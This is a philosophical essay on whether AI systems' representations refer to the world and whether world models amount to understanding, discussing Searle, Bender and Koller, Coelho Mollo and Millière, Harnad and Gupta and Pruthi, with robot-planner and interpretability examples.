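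In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues that no program could be enough for understanding. He imagines being locked in a room with Chinese texts, which he cannot read, and English instructions for matching their symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions about a story, and by following the instructions he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of the story. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

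According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and the paper, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the instructions and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The *robot reply* is that a computer's symbols would be connected to things if the computer controlled a robot that could see and move. Builders of multi-modal systems now add the cameras and motors this requires. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) sums up his view of the added sensors as "just more Chinese". Searle also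 points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough without causal relations to the outside world.

This answer is a stronger objection to the claim that a system understands the world than to the claim that its representations refer to it. Neuroscientists have good reason to say that the activity of a nerve cell that responds to edges represents edges, even though the cell has no understanding of them. Similarly, if a certain symbol reaches Searle whenever a cup is in front of the camera, and his response makes the arm steer around the cup, the symbol may well stand for the cup even though he doesn't know it.

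### The octopus and the uranium

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. The octopus has never seen a coconut or anything else the messages describe. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, and argued that nobody can learn this relation from the form of the messages alone. They expected the octopus to give itself away if asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult.

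*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that language models now answer such questions plausibly. It therefore assumes that the islanders never notice the switch, and asks whether the octopus's messages would mean anything if nobody interpreted them.

They argue that form and meaning are not as separate as the story suggests. People tend to mention events in the order they happened, and words for related things tend to occur together, so patterns in text partly reflect the world it describes. This connection to the world depends on other people, but so does much of human knowledge. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because a chain of testimony leads back to someone who dealt with it. A language model could be another link in such a chain.

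In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad replies that not all grounding can be indirect. His group found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, but a learner has to ground those 1,000 by recognizing and handling the things they name. People who read about uranium have already grounded such words, whereas a model trained only on text has grounded none. He thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it".

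Harnad, who says he only skimmed the paper, is partly answering a different question, which is what would make words mean something *to* a system. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a system's internal states can be about things, and they explicitly leave open whether the system understands anything. But a causal chain is not enough even for their claim. A photocopier that copies an article about uranium is also part of such a chain, and nothing inside it represents uranium.

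### Five kinds of grounding

Some of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", for which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings:

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | "Cup" and the cup on the table |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the system's own sensory or motor representations | "Cup" and a stored image of a cup |
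| Relational | A word and other words | "Cup" and "saucer" |
| Communicative | The ways different speakers use a word | Two people settle which cup they mean |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | "Cup" and a database entry |

They regard reference as central because the other kinds either connect representations to other representations or take reference for granted. Linking the word "cup" to an internal image doesn't explain what makes the image about cups. Harnad himself wrote that such an image no more means its object than the image in a camera does, and he also required a causal link to the object and a history of dealing with it. An encoder that gives a photo of a cup and the word "cup" similar tokens has matched two of its own representations. This is useful for combining modalities but doesn't settle what either representation refers to.

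### When a bowl triggers the cup state

Suppose one pattern in the arm's latent state becomes active when a cup is in front of the camera, but sometimes also when a bowl is. The response to the bowl could be an error, or the pattern could mean "cup or bowl". A theory of content has to distinguish these cases, because a representation must be able to be wrong.

On a simple *causal account*, a state means whatever reliably causes it. If bowls seen from the side reliably trigger the pattern, its content includes bowls seen from the side, so responding to one is not a mistake. Restricting the content to the most common cause doesn't help much. If the pattern responds to 95% of cups and 10% of bowls, cups cause about 99% of its responses in a kitchen with 90 cups and 10 bowls, but only 51% in a kitchen with 10 cups and 90 bowls. Adding a few more bowls to the second kitchen would make bowls the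 most common cause and so change what the pattern means, even though nothing in the robot had changed.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that the pattern means "cup" if bowls trigger it only because cups do, while cups would trigger it even if bowls did not. A bowl that triggers the pattern would then be a mistake. But this test is hard to apply to a neural network. If cups and bowls both trigger the pattern through the same detector for round rims, removing that detector breaks both connections, and neither connection seems to depend on the other.

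On *functional-history accounts*, what a state represents depends instead on why the state exists. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Similarly, a state represents cups if evolution or learning preserved it because it carried information about cups. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to the illusory edges of Kanizsa's triangle. The response is an error because these neurons evolved to detect real edges. A state can serve its function even if it often misfires. If missing a full cup causes a spill but mistaking a bowl for a cup causes only a small detour, training may favour a state that gives many false alarms.

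On this account, whether the bowl is an error depends on the robot's training:

| What training rewarded | What the pattern represents | Is the bowl an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up cups and leaving bowls | Cups | Yes |
| Clearing whatever blocks the drawer | Obstacles | No, if the bowl is in the way |
| Picking up cups, in kitchens without bowls | Cups, or small round containers | Unclear |

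The last row describes an old problem for the theory. A frog's detector may represent flies or just small dark moving things, since both descriptions fit the cases that kept frogs fed. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to demand a single exact content, because the theories are meant to explain behaviour and some vagueness does no harm. The vagueness does matter for a robot entering a kitchen with bowls, because the robot has made a mistake under one description of what it represents but not under the other.

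Functional-history accounts can therefore explain more easily than simple causal ones why representing the bowl as a cup is an error, but only when training distinguished cups from bowls. They also require evidence that training preserved a pattern because of the information it carries. Interpretability research usually does not provide this evidence, since probes and interventions cannot show why training preserved a pattern.

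Suppose an untrained network had, by chance, exactly the same parameters as a trained one. Because their account emphasizes history, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the untrained network's states would represent nothing, although they think even brief further training would begin to give those states functions. A robot with this network would move the cup and fetch the spoon just as well as a robot with the trained one. So if their account is right, reference provides a standard by which an agent's states are right or wrong, but it doesn't make the agent more capable.

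### What training can select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument that language models meet this standard relies on the training that follows text prediction. If judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one, training makes the preferred answers more likely. This preserves internal states that help the model get facts right, so those states acquire the function of tracking facts. The philosopher Grindrod objects that this stage of training is too minor to make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance is separate from reference, and that even simple organisms can have states with content. The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps the requirements of causal information and a history of selection, and still concludes that models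 trained on text can meet them.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the theory draws its plausibility from animal cases. A frog whose detector fires at shadows or pellets goes hungry, so its success depends directly on flies. A language model's success depends instead on human raters, and it is connected to the world only through them. Cojocariu argues that organisms achieve grounding through encounters that matter to them, as when a cat tracks a mouse, and that language only coordinates with this grounding.

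A borrowed connection to the world may still count as one, as the uranium example suggests. A stronger version of the objection is that raters can only reward what they believe to be accurate. If they share a mistake, training favours states that reproduce it, and by the theory's standard those states have the function of matching the raters' opinions. Preference training is therefore better evidence of reference when raters check the facts.

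Coelho Mollo and Millière's second, more tentative argument is that prediction alone can be enough for reference in limited domains. There are far more ways to describe situations than situations. If a cup has 18 possible states and each can be described with any of 1,000 sentence patterns, there are 18,000 sentences to learn, but a network that represents states and patterns separately has only 1,018 things to learn. Efficient prediction therefore favours internal states that track what the text is about. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, whose predictions change when researchers edit its internal representation of the board. However, the games it was trained on involved no physical board. The example therefore supports the claim that prediction can favour tracking whatever generated the data, but not the claim that prediction connects a network to objects.

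### Why a camera or a body is not enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that suitable training on text can give a model's representations reference to the world, even without extra senses or a body. They also conclude that adding a camera or an arm doesn't provide reference unless training selects internal states for the information those states carry about the world.

Their example for vision is CLIP, a model that learned to match photos with captions. They doubt that this training selects for anything beyond successful matching. But they argue that learning to predict words can select for states about things, and the same argument seems to apply to CLIP, since tracking which objects a photo contains is an efficient way to find its caption.

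A stronger argument is that connecting a language model to a robot does not by itself change what the model's states refer to. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot, but nobody retrains the model on whether the steps succeeded, so its states still refer to whatever they referred to before. Models such as RT-2, however, are trained further to turn images and instructions into successful movements, which plausibly gives their states new functions. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call such systems the most interesting recent cases because their training links perception, action and success.

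This distinction also applies to planners that use a JEPA. Attaching RoboJEPA's frozen visual encoder to a robot arm gives the encoder's states no new functions. Only the predictor, which was trained on robot recordings, could have acquired functions related to the effects of actions.

### What acting adds

Harnad gives action a central place in *Language Writ Large* (2024), where he describes direct grounding as learning to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, which animals and young children do by trial and error before they have any language. If the robot arm mistakes a wide bowl for a cup, its gripper will not fit around the bowl. People still choose the robot's goal, but this failure doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, so Cojocariu's objection about borrowed connections has much less force here.

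A reader of the 2026 post objects that engineers also tune the internal states of simple feedback controllers to produce successful behaviour. Defenders of the functional-history account can accept that such a controller represents something, perhaps a temperature, because they don't claim that representation requires intelligence.

A more serious challenge is that prediction error on recorded data is also a standard of success. If a video model predicts that a cup will stay upright and the recording shows it falling, the prediction is wrong, and no human judge is needed to establish that. Because the recording is of a real cup, the correction comes from the world even though the model took no action.

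This reply is right that learning from the world does not require acting, but recordings may lack the evidence needed to tell which of two things a representation refers to. For example, a flat cardboard picture of a cup can look just like a real cup to a fixed camera. As long as nobody touches either, a model can predict every frame perfectly without distinguishing them. Trying to pick up the picture with a robot arm would immediately reveal the difference. A video of someone else picking it up would too, so the advantage of acting is that the agent can produce the evidence instead of waiting for it.

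Information about actions can also help a model represent small objects. In the experiment by Strohm and colleagues, the model that lost track of its disc did far better once training also required it to recover the actions. But those actions were recorded in advance, so the model benefited from information about them without acting during training.

A system's actions affect what its states represent only if the results change the network. When RoboJEPA misses a cup, it takes a new image and plans again, but its parameters stay the same, so it may misread the next bowl in the same way. RS-JEPA is a better example of a system whose actions help determine what its states represent, because it trains its self-model on the subgoals it failed to reach.

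Even then, the content may not correspond to a human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that AI systems may divide the world in ways partly or wholly alien to us. If training rewarded only successful grasps, the pattern that seemed to represent cups might represent anything that fits an eight-centimetre gripper. In that case, it would be an error for the pattern to respond to a cup too wide to grasp, but not to a small bowl.

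## Whether having a world model amounts to understanding

A network's states can refer to cups even if the network understands nothing about them, as Coelho Mollo and Millière allow. Those who think that AI systems do understand parts of the world usually rely on a further argument:

1. People understand a part of the world by means of a mental model of it that they can run.
2. Some AI systems have such a model of some part of the world.
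3. So these systems understand that part, to the extent that their models are like ours.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. People see with their eyes, but an eye removed from the body can't see. The argument requires that having such a model be *sufficient* for understanding, while the first premise suggests at most that it is *necessary*.

People who connect world models with understanding differ on whether a world model is sufficient for it, as statements collected by Gupta and Pruthi show. The computer scientist Andrew Ng treats a good enough world model as sufficient. He wrote in 2023 that language models build models of the world complex enough for him to say that they understand it to some extent, and he cited Othello-GPT as compelling evidence. LeCun suggests only that world models may be what current systems lack. Melanie Mitchell writes that having them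 "seems key to human understanding", which also doesn't imply that they are sufficient. Keyon Vafa, a co-author of the taxi and orbit studies, told the Harvard Gazette that he judges whether a system understands by whether it reliably demonstrates a world model, which seems to make the model both necessary and sufficient.

If a coherent world model is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, then the impossible street map from the network trained on taxi routes is evidence that the network doesn't understand Manhattan. But a perfect map would not have been enough to show that it did.

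### Three accounts and a blocked drawer

Philosophers often introduce understanding by contrasting it with knowledge. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* adapts a case from Duncan Pritchard in which a family comes home to find its house burned down. The fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring was to blame. The boy now knows the cause, but Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned, because the boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

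Grimm replies that the boy understands a little if he grasps that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. The chief understands more because he can answer more of what the philosopher James Woodward calls "What if things had been different?" questions. On this account, to understand something is to grasp what it depends on, and understanding comes in degrees. For example, a cook whose eyes water knows that the onions are responsible, but a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds the onions release can also predict the effect of another vegetable that contains them.

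RS-JEPA, the planner that learned from its own failed pulls to move a cup before opening a drawer, is a useful test case. If we treat the cup as immovable once the drawer touches it, the dependence is simple. Let p be how far the arm pulls and g the gap between the drawer and the cup. The drawer then opens by

x = min(p, g)

A 15-centimetre pull opens the drawer 1 centimetre if the cup is 1 centimetre away. Moving the cup 5 centimetres further away would let the drawer open 6 centimetres, and moving it more than 14 would make no further difference. The planner seems, by Grimm's standard, to have some understanding of why the drawer sticks, because it compares the predicted results of pulling immediately and moving the cup first. How much it understands depends on things its success rate doesn't measure, such as whether it would predict the 6-centimetre opening or expect a box of the same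 size to block the drawer too.

Other accounts focus more on what someone can do with a representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Henk de Regt, Daniel Wilkenfeld and Catherine Elgin all hold that people who grasp how things are connected can apply that grasp to new cases and draw new inferences. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one. De Regt's more specific criterion for understanding a scientific theory is the ability to recognize its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly.

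By analogy, a planner that discovers the obstruction only by simulating thousands of pulls does rather badly. RS-JEPA does better because its self-model estimates where a pull will end without simulating the movements in between. It would do better still if it could use the same knowledge for another purpose, such as wedging a drawer shut with a cup. Current planners have a modest version of this flexibility, since they can accept a new goal picture.

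Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, sets a higher standard by tying this kind of understanding to skills, which differ from mere abilities partly because their owner has some cognitive control over when to use them. He concludes that no current or near-future algorithm has such understanding. RS-JEPA fails this test because its program determines when it searches. But it looks like engineers can meet the condition by degrees. Agima, the computer-using agent described earlier, already learns when another prediction is worth making.

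The third account concerns accuracy. Physicists explain motion with frictionless planes, which do not exist. Elgin argues that such falsehoods can be part of genuine understanding if they are close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand. Her opponents reply that an idealization helps only because of the truths that come with it. The planner's model also simplifies, and may represent the drawer as stopping at the cup when the cup would slide a few millimetres. On Elgin's view this need not prevent understanding, since the drawer stays shut either way. However, a physicist knows that the plane is an idealization and stops using it when friction matters. Nothing in the planner marks the immovable cup as a simplification, so the planner may still treat the cup as immovable when it is made of paper.

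An invented example by Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, shows how these accounts can conflict. One program predicts how far an object falls by looking up past measurements, and gets 83% of a test right. Another computes

d = ½gt²

where g is now the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It gets only 76% right because it ignores air resistance. If test performance *constitutes* understanding, the first program understands falling better. If performance is only *evidence* of understanding, the second may understand it better, because it represents how distance depends on time. Someone who cares only about abilities can reach the same verdict by testing a time that is missing from the table. For 1.5 seconds, the formula gives about 11 metres and the table gives nothing.

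### Dominoes, a proof and Bohr's atom

Gupta and Pruthi argue that a model that tracks objects and how their states change is not enough for human-level understanding. They use three cases in which other thinkers have described what understanding involves, rather than defining it themselves.

The first comes from Douglas Hofstadter's 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*. He imagines a computer made of dominoes that spring back up shortly after falling, so signals can travel along the same chain repeatedly. The chains branch, join and loop to form a network that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone sets up a row of 641 dominoes, the "input stretch", and tips the first. The dominoes in the "divisor stretch" fall if the network finds a divisor, and those in the "prime stretch" fall if it finds none.

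When the input is 641, a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls. A model that tracks every domino can explain this only by the fact that the domino's neighbour never fell, nor did the neighbour's neighbour, and so on. The better explanation is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that no amount of tracking dominoes would reveal this.

They are right that the simulation leaves out the most useful fact, but it can still answer what-if questions. If someone adds a domino to the input, the simulation will show the divisor stretch falling, since 642 is even. But it has to run again for each number. A person who knows that the domino falls exactly when the number has a divisor knows that it will fall for every larger even number, including those too large to simulate. They can also predict what a differently arranged network would do if it performed the same test. By Grimm's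 standard, this is a large difference in degree of understanding.

Their second case is mathematical proof. Each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a world model could treat the steps as states and check every transition. But the mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step still want to know why the steps come in this order, and don't think they have understood the proof until they know this.

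Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. It considers all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which

x² + 4yz = p

For p = 13 there are three triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rather complicated rule that pairs up the triples and always leaves exactly one unpaired, so the number of triples must be odd. Here the rule pairs the last two and leaves (1, 1, 3). A second rule swaps y and z. Because the number of triples is odd, this rule must also leave at least one triple unpaired, and in that triple y equals z. Here that triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

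Anyone who can follow the algebra can check the proof, yet many mathematicians say they struggle to understand it. Gupta and Pruthi cite the philosopher Jeremy Avigad's list of abilities that show understanding of a proof, such as picking out the key step, explaining why it was natural to try, and summarizing the strategy. They argue that a model of the logical states provides none of these abilities.

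This is true of a model that only checks steps, but a world model in the stricter sense must also predict what would happen if the conditions changed. Suppose someone tries the proof with p = 7, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. There are no triples, because an odd square plus a multiple of 4 always leaves remainder 1. The first rule then has no triple to leave unpaired, so the argument fails there. A system that could predict this would have found where the proof depends on the assumption about p, which is a good part of finding the key step. It still might not explain why anyone would think of these triples, but that puzzles the mathematicians too, even though they presumably have plenty of mental models.

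AI systems have proved major theorems since Gupta and Pruthi published their paper in March 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate hard optimization problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Such a proof shows AI can do more than check steps. The number of possible steps is far too large for blind search, so the system must somehow favour promising ones, which requires some of the sensitivity to order that Poincaré found missing from checking.

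However, a computer-checked proof establishes that the theorem is true but doesn't show how the system found it, whether the search depended on a world model, or whether the system could explain why its construction was a natural one to try. Mathematicians could examine these questions by asking the system for the key idea in a few sentences, then changing one assumption and asking which step fails.

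The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom. Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits and that an atom emits light when an electron jumps to a lower one. In hydrogen, a jump from the third orbit to the second releases about 1.9 electronvolts as red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres. Karl Popper held that understanding this theory requires knowing the problem it was meant to solve, which was to explain why heated gases emit light only at certain sharp wavelengths. Someone who can picture the jumping electrons but has never heard of these spectral lines will find the fixed orbits arbitrary. Gupta and Pruthi likewise distinguish picturing something from understanding it.

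This case depends on changing the subject. Chen and colleagues advise anyone who asks whether a system understands something to specify what that something is. Popper is talking about understanding Bohr's *theory*, whereas a world model of hydrogen represents the *atom*. It could predict the red line, and what would happen to it if the orbits had different energies, without containing anything about physics in 1913. A robot likewise doesn't need the history of furniture to understand why a drawer is stuck. (Bohr's orbits have also turned out not to exist, so anyone who learned something about atoms from them did so through a model that is not strictly true, as Elgin would expect.)

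The domino case is therefore the strongest of the three, because there the model and the understanding concern the same thing.

### Adding "641 is prime" to the model

Defenders of world models can reply that Gupta and Pruthi chose the wrong states. A model could have a state for "641 is prime" and a rule that connects it to the dominoes, or a state for the spectral lines that Bohr wanted to explain.

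Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply. They answer that if states could represent any abstraction, the theory would be unfalsifiable, because its defenders could respond to any failure of understanding by adding another state. It would also be circular, since world models would capture understanding only because someone had put the understanding into the states.

The first half of this rejoinder works against people who add states after the fact, but not against claims about particular networks. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues found an abstract structure that nobody had built into the network. Nanda's team trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network first memorized its training examples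 and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers then worked out how it did this. The network had come to represent each number a as an angle of 360° × a/113, and to add angles using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A full turn returns the angle to its start, so the wrapping happens automatically. Switching off parts of the network confirmed that this mechanism, not the memorized examples, produced the correct answers to new sums.

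The claim that the network had learned the principle was falsifiable, because the researchers might have found only a table of memorized sums. Researchers could run the same kind of test for the dominoes by training a network to predict which ones fall, then using probes and interventions to look for a state that tracks primality across many inputs and layouts. They could easily find no such state, because primality is much harder to learn than addition on a circle.

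The charge of circularity is harder to answer. The term "world model" doesn't specify which abstractions a system needs. We need a further idea to decide that primality matters more than the colour of the dominoes. One candidate is Grimm's view that understanding requires whatever allows the system to answer a wide range of what-if questions. The world model is then only part of an account of understanding.

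Gupta and Pruthi leave open the possibility that AI systems can understand, now or in the future. They write that such systems may come to understand by means that go beyond world models or are unrelated to them. They also call world-model research the most significant component among current approaches to a theory of machine understanding.

### Understanding by task and by degree

Several researchers take positions between full understanding and none. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A system has *instrumental* knowledge if it can successfully do a wide range of tasks. It has *worldly* knowledge if it gets its answers by using a model that preserves the causal structure of real things. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the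 box every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it gave the wrong answer eight times. A model of how objects balance would not care which words describe them, so GPT-4 was probably relying on how often the phrases occur. (The Gazette later quoted Vafa on a language model that correctly stacked a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and grass, so this failure should not be held against current systems.)

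Yildirim and Paul treat having a world model as a matter of degree rather than something a system either does or doesn't have. They expect a system to learn only as much detail as its usual tasks justify, because detailed models take a lot of computation to run. People also adjust the detail to the task. A rough mental simulation is enough to predict whether spilled water will run left or right, but predicting its path requires a finer one. People who plan a route through a maze seem to represent only the walls that affect the route. Similarly, an AI planner needs little detail to predict that a cup will block a drawer, but more to predict whether a push will tip the cup over.

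On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the planner understands drawers in general, because its model may be good enough for opening them but not for repairing them. This seems right, and the same seems true of most people. Yildirim and Paul avoid the word "understanding", which they consider less well defined than "knowledge", but they ask whether understanding could be analyzed in terms of worldly knowledge.

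Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding by level instead of by task. *Conceptual* understanding connects the many appearances of one thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, a single feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature affected its answers. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into facts, such as where the bridge is. It also includes tracking changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. *Principled* understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them, as the adding network did.

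Beckmann and Queloz's main reservation is that language models use many mechanisms of widely varying quality at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with the output of separate mechanisms that worked out the last digits, and correctly answered 95. But a bad mechanism can also override a good one. Researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the logic of a syllogism, yet the models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises sounded absurd. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice and correct it, and that people seek a few principles that explain a great deal. A correct answer from a language model is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person.

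They also distinguish principles that a model learned in training from those it can work out when given a new kind of problem. In 2025 they wrote that language models were worse at working out new principles, as shown by ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a new rule from a few examples. That gap has narrowed a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). We can't tell from the score whether the model used one principle or many shortcuts, but shortcuts specific to familiar puzzles would solve few of these.

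Mitchell emphasizes abstraction and causation. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she describes a program that had become very good at the video game Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bat a ball at bricks. When researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, the program's performance collapsed. The program had apparently learned patterns of pixels instead of the concepts of paddle, ball and brick. Raising the table by two centimetres would be a similar test for the drawer planner.

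Mitchell also points out that a map or a mechanical model of the planets is useful only to someone who can read it, and asks what serves as the user inside a brain or a machine. In RS-JEPA, it is the search for subgoals. If that search counts as using the model, a user can be quite simple. Those who think the search is too simple to count need to say what else a user requires, and many of them think a user must be conscious.

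### Experience and a life in the world

Some philosophers hold that understanding involves experience. Chen and colleagues mention a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not yet had the experiences that understanding love requires, not that she is misusing the word. Imagination may matter as well. Someone who knows that the sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the earth seems to understand this better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. If a robot planner has no experiences, it would lack any understanding that depends on them.

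De Regt replies that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actually understanding something. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often feel sure they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, until they try to explain it. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the "aha" feeling, but it doesn't address the mother's point, which is about the experience of love itself.

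Chen and colleagues suggest a better reply, which is that people may need to experience love to build a model of it, but the understanding consists in the model and not in the experience. A system that acquired an equally good model in some other way would then understand love too, though it is doubtful that any system could. Experience is a much less plausible requirement for understanding the blocked drawer than for understanding a grieving person, because it is hard to think of a question about the drawer that a conscious being could answer and an unconscious planner with a good enough model could not.

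The philosopher Cheryl Chen makes a different objection in the Harvard Gazette. She argues that to understand genuinely, "you need to be kind of embedded in the world", and that ChatGPT is not. When a person says "It's raining", by contrast, we assume that they know about weather, have felt rain on their skin, and have perhaps regretted leaving an umbrella at home.

She is right that, among people, saying the sentence is good evidence of the rest, because the same experience usually produces both. A language model can learn the sentence without the rest, just as it can pass a bar exam without having met a client. This shows that we need better evidence of understanding in machines. It doesn't yet show that understanding requires the experience, since people understand quite a lot about the inside of the sun without anyone having been there.

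A system's history may also help determine whom it understands, much as it helps determine what a representation refers to. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex. It has never met a second patient, Alex B., who is so similar that treating her instead would have left it in exactly the same internal state. The therapist seems to understand Alex but not Alex B. This doesn't show that history makes the understanding deeper, since the therapist would do equally well with Alex B. from their first session.

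The objection applies less to robots than to ChatGPT. RS-JEPA, for example, has practised on real drawers. It still has nothing to lose if a drawer stays shut, so those who think understanding requires caring about the outcome will not accept practice as a substitute. But they would have to explain how a removal man who doesn't care whether the drawer opens can still understand the problem.

### What a test could settle

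In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, researchers in language processing were almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The result doesn't show whether they disagreed about how such models would behave or about what counts as understanding.

Many of the disagreements in this section are about facts. Researchers can find out whether the planner predicts 6 centimetres when the cup moves by 5, whether it handles a box or a higher table, and whether one internal state underlies all these predictions. They can also look for a state that tracks primality in a network trained on dominoes, and measure how often a language model's shortcuts override its better mechanisms. Someone who says AI systems have only surface patterns and someone who says they have causal models should expect different results in these tests.

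Whether a system is conscious is also a question of fact, but there is no accepted method for answering it. Experiments on the planner can't settle whether understanding *requires* consciousness. Two people could agree that the planner answers every what-if question about drawers and that it feels nothing, and still disagree about whether it understands drawers. Such experiments also can't settle whether understanding a theory requires knowing its history, as Popper held.

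Disputes about the meaning of a word can have practical consequences. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, uses "understanding" as an example of a concept that travels from one setting to another, in this case from people to generative AI. His pluralism, inspired by Wittgenstein, allows more than one legitimate use of the word but doesn't treat every use as equally good. When we say that a doctor understands anxiety, we usually imply that the doctor will notice an unusual case, knows the limits of the treatment, and has some idea of what the patient is going through. Chen and colleagues ask whether an AI psychiatrist should be allowed to prescribe drugs for anxiety, and point out that experts could agree on all the facts about the system and still answer differently because they mean different things by "understand". A hospital facing that decision can directly test whether the system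 notices unusual cases and knows the limits of the treatment, but it has to decide whether treating patients well also requires some idea of what they are going through.
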